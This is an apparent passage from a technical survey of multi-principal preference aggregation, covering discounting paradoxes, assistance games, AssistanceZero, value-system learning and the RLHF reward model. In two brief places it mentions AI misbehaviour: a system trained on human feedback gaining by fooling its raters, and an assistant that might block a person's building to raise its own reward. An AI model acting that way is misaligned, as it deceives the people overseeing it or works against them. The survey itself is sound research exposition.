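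Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, observed both effects in a small grid world. One principal wanted the machine to reach Goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted Goal 2 and believed that one move in five slips. In a world without slips, the machine first headed for Goal 2, then turned towards Goal 1 after eight successful moves. Under the second principal's beliefs, such a run had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so that principal's relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its initial value. In a slippery world, the first move slipped, so the first principal's weight dropped to zero at once and the machine went to Goal 2.

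### Is the bet a good bargain?

A principal who loses a bet may want to back out of the contract. Desai and colleagues simulated 100 continuations from each point on the machine's path to estimate the payoff the losing principal would expect there. In the world without slips, this expected payoff stayed high until the machine turned, then fell sharply. Critch and Russell accept that their scheme works only if principals still honour the contract after its bets are settled.

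Pitis's deeper objection is that the outcome is socially suboptimal when the machine is better informed than its principals. In the cake example, the bet delivers a total of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting delivers 40. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they can't both be right because the total is only 30. If the machine knows that both colours are equally likely, it can calculate that the bet gives each of them 15 on average, so both would do better to share.

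Economists call this problem spurious unanimity. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) recalls a standard example from 2004, in which two people agree to a duel because each expects to win. They agree only because their opposite beliefs and opposite wishes cancel out. One remedy is to require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members' tastes agree, as *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) does for people who may each hold a range of probabilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports a result that the group's beliefs must then be weighted averages of its members' beliefs. A robot that averaged Alice's and Bob's beliefs equally would put the chance of a red cake at 50% and split it.

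Critch and Russell, however, want principals to agree to share a machine at all, because two nations that cannot agree may race to build separate and more dangerous ones. Agreement depends on how attractive the policy looks to each side beforehand. They also assume that the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so the bet does not exploit either side's ignorance of the other's view.

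Which argument is stronger depends on whether the principals could refuse. Two firms that negotiate a joint venture may bet if they like. But in a public service, a patient who misjudged the odds of a treatment does not deserve less care for it, so the machine should use the best available probabilities for everyone.

### Work and play

Jackson and Yariv point out that differences in patience resemble differences in belief. If we treat each period as a possible state of the world, a person's discount factors act like probabilities. The same difficulty therefore arises when people differ in patience, even if they all agree on the facts.

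Pitis illustrates it with one person who has two goals, work and play. Each day the person does one or the other. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure lies mostly in the present. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives the following values:

| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
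| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same table, and the best plan is again to play first and work later. Somebody who replans every day plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, and this example has only one state. A policy that plays once and then works depends on the past, so no Markov reward can make it the only optimal policy. In the earlier problems with Markov rewards, a single goal such as equal treatment already depended on the past. Here each goal has a Markov reward, and the problem arises only when the goals are combined.

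### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The theorem asks four things of the combined preference:

- It satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, as each individual preference does.
- It is dynamically consistent. If the group prefers one plan for tomorrow to another when it looks ahead today, it still prefers that plan when tomorrow comes. Each individual preference must meet this condition too.
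- It satisfies Pareto indifference, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- The method works for any individual preferences of this kind, and each individual has some influence on the result.

Take two people with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and two plans, X and Y, that start with the same action today and differ from tomorrow on. Let D₁ and D₂ be how much better X is than Y for each person, measured tomorrow. Today, each person discounts this difference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's preference today is a weighted sum of theirs:

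w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

We can also calculate it in the other order. Tomorrow the group's preference will be w₁D₁ + w₂D₂, and dynamic consistency means that the group's preference today is this sum times a discount factor γ of its own:

γ × (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two results must be equal for every pair of plans. If the first person is indifferent between X and Y and the second is not, D₁ is 0, so γ must equal γ₂. If only the second is indifferent, γ must equal γ₁. The group can therefore meet all four conditions only if everyone has the same discount factor.

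A designer could impose one discount factor on everyone, much as they can impose one set of probabilities. Pitis leaves open whether any discount factor is objectively right. A shared discount factor is harder to defend than shared probabilities, because evidence can show that Bob was wrong about the cake but not that he is wrong to care less about next year.

### The economists' version

Jackson and Yariv had reached a similar conclusion about groups that share a stream of consumption. Their example is a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the earlier reward. If both rewards move one day later, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and the couple prefers to wait. Although each is consistent alone, together they show present bias, meaning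 they are less patient about immediate rewards than about later ones. In a large population whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total weight on period t is 1/(1 + t). This is the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists and economists often use to describe impulsive individuals.

Their theorem covers weighted sums and every other smooth formula for combining utilities. If all members have different discount factors, a formula that respects unanimity and is time-consistent by the theorem's definition must reflect only one member's preferences.

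Voting doesn't help. In the example below, three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on three streams of consumption over three periods. The numbers fit Jackson and Yariv's general example.

| Stream | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

One majority prefers B to A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. No option is a stable winner, so the person with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), keeps both results.

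Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem about dictatorship needs more than time consistency in the ordinary sense. They separate three properties:

- Time consistency: the best plan today is still the best plan tomorrow. Pitis calls this dynamic consistency.
- Time invariance: the ranking of future plans is the same at whatever date somebody makes it.
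- Stationarity: on any one date, putting the same first step in front of two plans does not change their order.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv show that a group whose members have different discount factors cannot have stationary preferences, but they also assume time invariance without saying so clearly. A group that gives up time invariance can be time-consistent and non-dictatorial.

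The distinction also affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's experiment. Participants acted as planners and chose payments for other people. The experimenters set those people's discount factors through exchange rates between coloured tokens and money. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense. Millner and Heal object that participants made each choice only once. To test whether people keep to a plan, an experimenter has to let time pass and ask them again, so the results are good evidence only against stationarity.

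### Weights with a memory

Pitis's way out of the impossibility is to drop the assumption that the same weights apply after every history. After each step, the machine multiplies every objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor:

new weight = old weight × γᵢ.

In the work and play example, both weights start at 1. After one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. The person goes to work, as planned. These totals are the original 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.5 of play already enjoyed, so their order is unchanged.

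Millner and Heal derived the same rule seven years earlier. They show that, for weighted sums of the usual kind, it is the only rule that makes the group consistent. They also explain that weights that shrink over time, applied to returns counted from today, lead to the same choices as fixed weights applied to returns counted from the starting date. Critch and Russell's theorem already allows for this, because their utilities apply to the whole sequence of events. In effect, a machine whose principals differ in both beliefs and patience multiplies each person's weight by how well that person predicted and by how much that person has discounted.

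For this, the machine needs to store only one extra number per objective, not a complete history. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed. The rule does not specify the group's own discount factor. Pitis considers that an ethical question, which nobody should settle just because some choice seems to work.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study how to compute the best policy. In their example, another Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it, which costs each of them 1 million in the year of the work and raises their annual earnings to 6 million each from then on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. From their formula we can work out the discounted payoffs in millions:

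| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never does, but the total is highest if they wait exactly two years. A manager who replans every year with equal weights would always find it best to wait two more years, and would never expand. A manager without a calendar can do a little better by chance. Continuing unchanged with probability 3/4 each year gives a total of 13.67. (The paper prints this probability as 1/4, which is the chance of expanding.)

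Bahmani and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs no memory beyond a step counter. In the long run, the policy follows the most patient principal's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds this long-run policy, then works backwards through the early steps, where the less patient principals still matter. It runs in polynomial time unless two discount factors are extremely close. In one of their examples, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, it takes 762 steps before the more patient principal's preferences determine the policy. Requiring a policy without memory worsens the result and also makes the problem harder, since deciding whether such a policy can reach a given total is NP-hard.

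To be fair over time, a machine needs a fuller record of what has happened. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) discuss Pitis's result and propose that a machine could serve different people at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food so far, and the final score is the product of all these counts.

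Suppose there are only two friends and twenty dinners. If the assistant alternates between them, the counts are 5 and 5 after ten dinners and 10 and 10 after twenty, for a score of 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If one friend gets the first ten dinners and the other gets the next ten, the final counts are the same, but the score is 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0. To plan for this score, the assistant has to know who got which dinners as well as how many have passed.

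How often to check for fairness is a separate choice. Klassen and colleagues build on *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), which uses the example of sharing 24 doughnuts among three children. A machine that hands out one doughnut at a time cannot keep the shares equal at every moment, but it can make them equal after each dozen.

### Should the first plan bind everyone later?

A drawback of dynamic consistency is that tomorrow's ranking must agree with today's, so every later ranking depends on the preferences held on the first day. In the hotel, Bob's weight relative to Alice's halves every year, so after ten years it is 1/1024. That was acceptable to Bob at the start, when he hardly cared about the tenth year, but when that year arrives, he cares about it as much as he once cared about the first.

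Millner and Heal think a planner should often keep to the weights set at the start when the same people are present throughout. Suppose twin sisters inherit a fortune, and a planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant weights would look only at the future and give Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again. Most people would find this unfair. A planner who keeps to the original weights would let Bertha keep her savings.

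They also give the example of a country that has discovered oil and whose citizens are born and die while the oil lasts. They expect each generation to decide by its own views, so time-invariant preferences better describe the country's likely behaviour. They don't claim that the country ought to decide this way.

Pitis makes the moral claim that a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' preferences. Giving every future generation a positive weight in one sum doesn't solve the problem, because with infinitely many generations and bounded utilities, the weights become negligible for all generations after some finite initial group. A designer could instead ignore time and look for the best policy that never depends on the past. In the example, that policy is to always work, which is worth 3.00 to each day's planner. But if the first planner plays once, that planner gets 3.20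 and all later ones still get 3.00, so this approach misses an improvement that hurts nobody.

Pitis therefore looks for a compromise. Discounting leaves the first planner with little interest in the distant future. Playing once and then working for 30 days already yields about 3.09, whatever happens afterwards, compared with 3.00 for always working. So a machine could follow each planner for a fixed number of steps, then reset the weights for the next. In the example, it would play once at the start of each period.

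Pitis prefers a smoother method, historical discounting, in which the influence of earlier planners fades gradually:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (the weight that the present generation would choose).

Here γ is the group's discount factor, and η is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much the past counts. With η = 1, the first planner decides everything that follows, while with η = 0, every planner ignores the past. If γ is 0.9 in the original example, η has to be above 0.9 for the machine to go to work after one day of play.

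Pitis tests the method with preferences that change. The wish for immediate play is replaced over the first ten steps by a wish for occasional play. Occasional play earns 0.5 only after a long enough break and has a discount factor of 0.9. The last column shows the value of the result to the first planner.

| η | What the machine does | Value to the first planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
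| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.90, the first planner keeps 97% of the best possible value, and the machine still adopts the new preferences after 15 steps. With η = 0.98, the first planner loses almost nothing, but the machine goes 50 steps without acting on the wish for occasional play, long after everyone has come to hold it. The table doesn't include results for the later planners, so it can't be used to determine which η is fairest. To compare values of η, a designer would have to weigh one generation's utility against another's, and Pitis leaves open how to do that.

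A good value of η probably depends on the application. *Welfarist Control Design* suggests that a society may not want how it shared a resource ten years ago to affect today's decisions, and proposes discounting the past or considering only a recent window. In the twins' case, Ada's spending would eventually fall outside such a window, and the planner would start taking Bertha's savings again.

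## What if the machine must learn the values?

Every method so far for combining people's rewards assumes the rewards are given. Often nobody can supply them, so the machine has to infer them from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or close to it.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000. If the car from the first section always drives slowly, its original rewards explain this, and so do the same rewards multiplied by ten. A reward of 0 for everything also explains it, because every policy then has a return of 0 and is optimal. Watching the car for longer can't rule out the zero reward, which is compatible with anything the car might do. A machine that settles on the zero reward has learned nothing, but rescaled rewards cause trouble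 only when the machine adds them to other people's rewards.

Observed choices also leave the rejected options unranked. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that if a person always picks option a over b and c, any reward function that ranks a highest fits, even if it ranks b and c in the wrong order. That order matters once a is unavailable. A single choice also reveals little about how a person weighs two values. In their example, a traveller chooses between a city route and a motorway. If efficiency has weight w and sustainability has 1 − w, the motorway wins whenever w is below 8/11, or about 0.73, so a traveller who takes it may care mostly about saving time or not care about it at all.

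A common remedy is to assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is its action-value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The zero reward now predicts random behaviour, so consistent behaviour rules it out. How often someone chooses an option also indicates how strongly they prefer it. If someone takes one of two routes 73% of the time and β is 1, the routes differ in value by 1. But a difference of 10 with a β of 0.1 predicts the same 73%, so the scale remains unknown.

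### A reward that only one player knows

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the human as a demonstrator who acts as if the machine were not there. An assistance game puts both in the same environment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after Alan Fern and colleagues proposed a similar one in 2014. The reward for a step, R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), depends on the state, the human's action, the machine's action and a goal θ. Both players receive this reward, but only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities by watching the human. A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected return, where the human's policy can depend on θ and the machine's only on what has happened so far.

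Suppose a person wants tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. The right drink gives both players a reward of 10, and the wrong one gives −5. If the machine makes tea at once, the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4. Asking first reduces the reward by 1, but if the person answers correctly, the machine always brings the right drink and the return is 10 − 1 = 9. Acting at once is better only if the machine assigns one drink a probability above 14/15 (about 93%).

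So the machine asks without being told to. It also has no reason to convince the person that the wrong drink was the right one, because its reward depends on the person's real goal, not their approval. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, count this as a major advantage over training on human feedback, where a system can gain by fooling its raters.

The advantage of asking depends on a correct model of how people respond. Suppose the person mishears the question so often that only 60% of the answers are correct, but the machine treats every answer as correct. Asking then yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) − 1 = 3, which is worse than guessing.

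### Actions as signals

A machine often cannot ask what a person values and has to infer it from the person's ordinary actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two four-block shapes, a low one and a tall one. Two blocks are already stacked, the person places the third, and the robot places the fourth. Placing the third block beside the stack is the only useful move for the low shape, but for the tall shape it is just as good as placing the block on top.

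A robot that uses ordinary inverse learning assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants the low shape then puts the block beside the stack with probability 1, and someone who wants the tall shape does so with probability ½. If the robot's initial probability for the low shape is b, seeing a block beside the stack raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.3 the result is 0.46, so the robot still finishes the tall shape. Putting the block on top is no better, because it rules out the low shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape has no move that will produce it, however rational the robot assumes they are.

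The robot can resolve this by assuming that the person chooses moves with such a robot in mind. Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. The robot can therefore infer from a block beside the stack that the person wants the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies for a class of games in which both players can work out an unambiguous match between goals and actions.

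The new robot does slightly worse than the ordinary one if the person acts as if alone. With b = 0.3, the ordinary robot builds the right shape 70% of the time, because it always builds the tall one, while the new robot builds the right one 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 65% of the time. But the person can correct the new robot by learning to signal, and nothing they could learn would correct the ordinary one.

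Most assistance games have no such shortcut. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who have to learn to coordinate over many rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The number of pairs grows exponentially, so a program can't try them all. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

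Their algorithms run in polynomial time and earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark's total, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks toward zero. The proof relies on diminishing returns. Each useful response added to the assistant's repertoire gives the person another way to get what they want, but adds less when the repertoire is already good. Halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or only four times as many if the players agree in advance on a code linking the person's actions to the assistant's policies.

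They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share above 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. Few complexity theorists expect that to hold, because it would mean that fast randomised programs could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The limit concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the exact solution for the block-building games. The algorithms also assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round. A machine that serves someone with hidden preferences often doesn't get this feedback, and the problem can only be harder without it.

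### A house with a hidden plan

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰. It takes place on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

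Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a model of the person to imitate real players, then held it fixed and looked for the assistant's best response to it. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so the clearest pattern in a very noisy reward was that placing blocks lowered it. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from placing any.

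AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. Searching this way requires knowing each move's reward and what happens next, and here both depend on the hidden plan. A neural network therefore predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, as well as which moves look promising and how good the position is. The search uses these predictions, and its results train the network further.

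| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

These are averages over 1,000 episodes with houses the assistant had not seen in training. The assistant does just as well without search during the game, so extra computation at that stage doesn't explain the result.

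Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. The first learned to predict the person's next actions. The second had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert helper. In tests with an improved model of the person, which needed 245 actions when working alone, these assistants saved four or five actions and AssistanceZero saved about 65. The researchers did not compare these results with full training on human feedback, partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge.

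In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

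Handling such a huge number of goals is a real computational advance, but the assistant is uncertain only about a blueprint. In its training task, the person has a complete plan from the start, and a good house is one that matches that plan cell by cell. People who care about fairness or safety seldom have such a definite plan in mind.

### Do people act nearly rationally?

In the same project, Laidlaw and colleagues directly tested the assumption behind most inverse learning. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared the recordings with several models. Two models learned to build as well as possible, one learned to imitate the recordings, and one combined imitation with planning. The prediction error in the table is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people did. The other columns give the share of the house that each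 model completed when building alone.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The near-optimal models predict people badly and build about three times as much as real people do in the first three minutes. Pure imitation predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate, so it builds too slowly. Adding planning to imitation brings the pace close to that of real people, and models that combine the two also produced the best assistants. So people do pursue their goal, but a designer needs data on how they pursue it. In the formal game, a person's actions can depend only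 on the state and the goal, but a model that remembered earlier moves predicted people's actions better, perhaps partly because those moves reveal how skilled a player is.

This was an easy case for the assumption, because everyone could see the plan. Learning values requires further assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people choose by their values and that needs or other goals only break ties, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Under this assumption, a thrifty student who takes an expensive fast train because of an exam would appear to value speed over money.

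Learning also depends on how the reward changes over time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preference change every round, but only in a sequence that doesn't depend on the players' actions. They prove that learning has fundamental limits without this condition.

### Named values and personal weights

A reward function learned from behaviour doesn't show which human values it serves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn a shared grounding, with one reward function for each named value, and a value system for each person, which consists of the weights that person gives to these rewards.

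To learn the grounding in their study of individual agents, they use comparisons of trajectories on one value at a time. Each comparison includes the strength of the difference. If two trajectories score A and A′ on a value, the strength is

y = e^A / (e^A + e^A′).

The city route and the motorway have efficiency scores of −1.8 and −2.1, so y is 0.57. This number determines the size of the gap between the scores, which a ranking alone would not. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a network reproduces all the strengths, and a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, its scores differ from the true ones only by a constant. Adding a constant to a value's scores doesn't change any weighted ranking, and neither does multiplying the scores for all values by the same positive factor. Multiplying the scores for only one value can change the ranking, as when doubling the efficiency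 scores sent the traveller through the city. If experts can't give exact strengths, ratings on a scale can approximate them.

Inverse reinforcement learning then only has to find the weights. In a simulated fire, where firefighters weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs, it recovered the weights almost exactly. For example, it estimated weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

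On a map of Shanghai with 714 road segments, the program reproduced the agents' routes perfectly, but sometimes with the wrong weights. One agent had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the program found 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The learned weights still ranked 95% of random pairs of routes correctly, but they could mislead a designer if electric cars broke the link between speed and fuel. The task was also made easier by giving the program the simulated agents' exact policies, so it did not have to estimate them from a few trips.

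### Groups within a society

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, had already applied the two layers to a whole society. Lera-Leri and colleagues sought a single consensus for everyone, but this method sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights on top of one shared grounding. Three measures describe the result:

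- Coherence: how often the grounding agrees with people's own comparisons on a single value, averaged over people and values.
- Representativeness: how often a group's weights reproduce its members' choices, averaged over people.
- Conciseness: the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree.

Giving every person a separate group would make representativeness as high as possible, but many groups would then be nearly identical and conciseness would be close to 0. The method looks for the groups that maximise

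conciseness ÷ (1 − representativeness),

using only groundings with the highest possible coherence.

The program starts with a random grounding and random weights for a chosen number of groups. It puts each person in the group whose weights best reproduce their choices. It then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit those choices better and to push the most similar groups apart. A penalty grows whenever coherence falls below the best level reached so far, which makes it harder for the program to improve its predictions by distorting what a value means. The program repeats these steps many times. Because it can get stuck on a poor solution, it also keeps several candidates, sometimes adds or removes a group at random, and discards the worst candidates.

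The test used real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two connections nine times. The connections differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The three values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The figures below are averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Main weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
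| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The three groups had an overall representativeness of 84.5%, compared with 80.7% for a single group that cared only about comfort. Their conciseness was 0.429, so the formula gives 0.429 ÷ 0.155, or about 2.8. The formula rated two groups higher, but two groups reproduced only 81.5% of choices, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three. The three groups also fit the travellers' trip purposes, which the program did not use. Business trips were 2.4 times as common in the time group as among all travellers, and shopping trips were almost twice as common in the cost group.

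However, a single reward model for everyone, with the same network design but no named values, reproduced 96.4% of the choices. Either the travellers differ less than the three groups suggest, or the network memorised many choices, which is possible because each traveller compared different trips. In either case, much of the remaining error comes from modelling the choices as a weighted sum of three values chosen in advance. But the single model's coherence was around 0.5 or lower for every value, so nobody could use it to explain a recommendation in terms of comfort or cost.

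*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to MDPs, where the machine also has to act. The machine learns a value system and a policy for each group. It keeps asking people to compare trajectories from its exploration, because a reward that fits earlier comparisons may fail in situations a new policy leads to.

The tests used simulated people in two environments. One was a version of the firefighter task, with 15 agents and five value systems. The other was a driving task, with 28 agents and 14 value systems, in which the agents cared about reaching the destination, pedestrian safety and comfort. The baselines were the 2025 method, without the extra questions, and PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns several rewards from preferences but does not form groups. The last column gives the most total weighted reward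 an agent could lose by relying on the group policies instead of the best known ones.

| Environment | Method | Coherence | Representativeness | Conciseness | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 2025 method | 0.86 | 0.915 | 0.163 | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 0.89 | 0.922 | 0.067 | 1.2 |
| Firefighters | New method | 0.96 | 0.968 | 0.049 | 0.2 |
| Car | 2025 method | 0.70 | 0.771 | 0.051 | 18.6 |
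| Car | PbMORL | 0.76 | 0.890 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Car | New method | 0.84 | 0.908 | 0.044 | 1.5 |

In the firefighter task, the 2025 method reproduced choices almost as well as PbMORL, but its policies were useless. So a reward function can predict most of what people choose and still produce bad policies. The new method did best on every measure except conciseness, usually with four groups for the firefighters and four to six for the drivers.

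The extra questions are the main obstacle to using the method with real people. In the firefighter experiment, the program stopped every 500 steps while 11 of the 15 agents each answered questions about 300 pairs of trajectories. Over 200,000 steps, that adds up to 1.3 million answers, an average of 88,000 per agent. Every answer covered each value separately as well as the overall preference. The paper lists asking fewer questions as a requirement for real use.

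### Do people mean the same thing by a value?

A shared grounding works only if people nearly agree on what each value means. The two uHelp communities disagreed about fairness, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people in multicultural societies may not agree closely enough.

None of the three studies tests the assumption. In the simulations, all agents share one grounding by design. In the Swiss study, the researchers defined the values themselves, treating comfort as fewer changes and shorter intervals between trains, and did not ask the travellers for their own definitions. Coherence reached a perfect 1, which confirms that the program can learn the researchers' definitions. In 28% of the choices, neither connection was better on both counts, so the program could treat either one as more comfortable, depending on which helped to explain the choices. The high weight on comfort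 may partly reflect this freedom.

If the assumption fails, the method can treat a disagreement about meaning as one about priorities. Suppose Ana and Ben both care only about comfort, but Ana means few changes and Ben means short intervals between trains. If the grounding follows Ana, comfort won't explain Ben's choices. If frequent trains also tend to be fast, the program may wrongly put him in the time group.

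A designer can detect this by asking people directly which connection is more comfortable. Suppose half agree with Ana and half with Ben, and the two views conflict on 28% of the pairs. Any shared grounding then contradicts half the people on those pairs, so its coherence for comfort can't exceed 1 − ½ × 0.28 = 86%. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning a separate grounding for each person in future work. That would represent Ben correctly, but a weight of 0.9 on comfort would no longer mean the same thing for him as for Ana. Comparing or grouping people by their weights would then need a new justification.

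## Whose preferences does training on human feedback combine?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues group people while learning from their choices. Developers of language models usually skip this step. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they pool many annotators' choices and fit one reward function to them. If the annotators disagree, the fitting procedure settles the disagreement, so it works as a voting rule, although nobody chose it as one.

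### One prompt, one response

The formal model is an MDP with a single step. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the task then ends. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability of each choice:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

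This applies the earlier assumption of noisy choice to two options. Developers look for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

They then train the language model to maximise

expected reward − λ × (divergence of the new model from the original).

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets how heavily the developers penalise drift. The best new policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two responses are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% when λ = 1 and 99% when λ = 0.2. A response that the original model never gives still has a probability of zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) therefore describes this training as reweighting responses the model already supports.

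A one-step model has no transitions or discounting, so a clarifying question gets credit for the better answer that follows two messages later only if the annotator foresees that answer.

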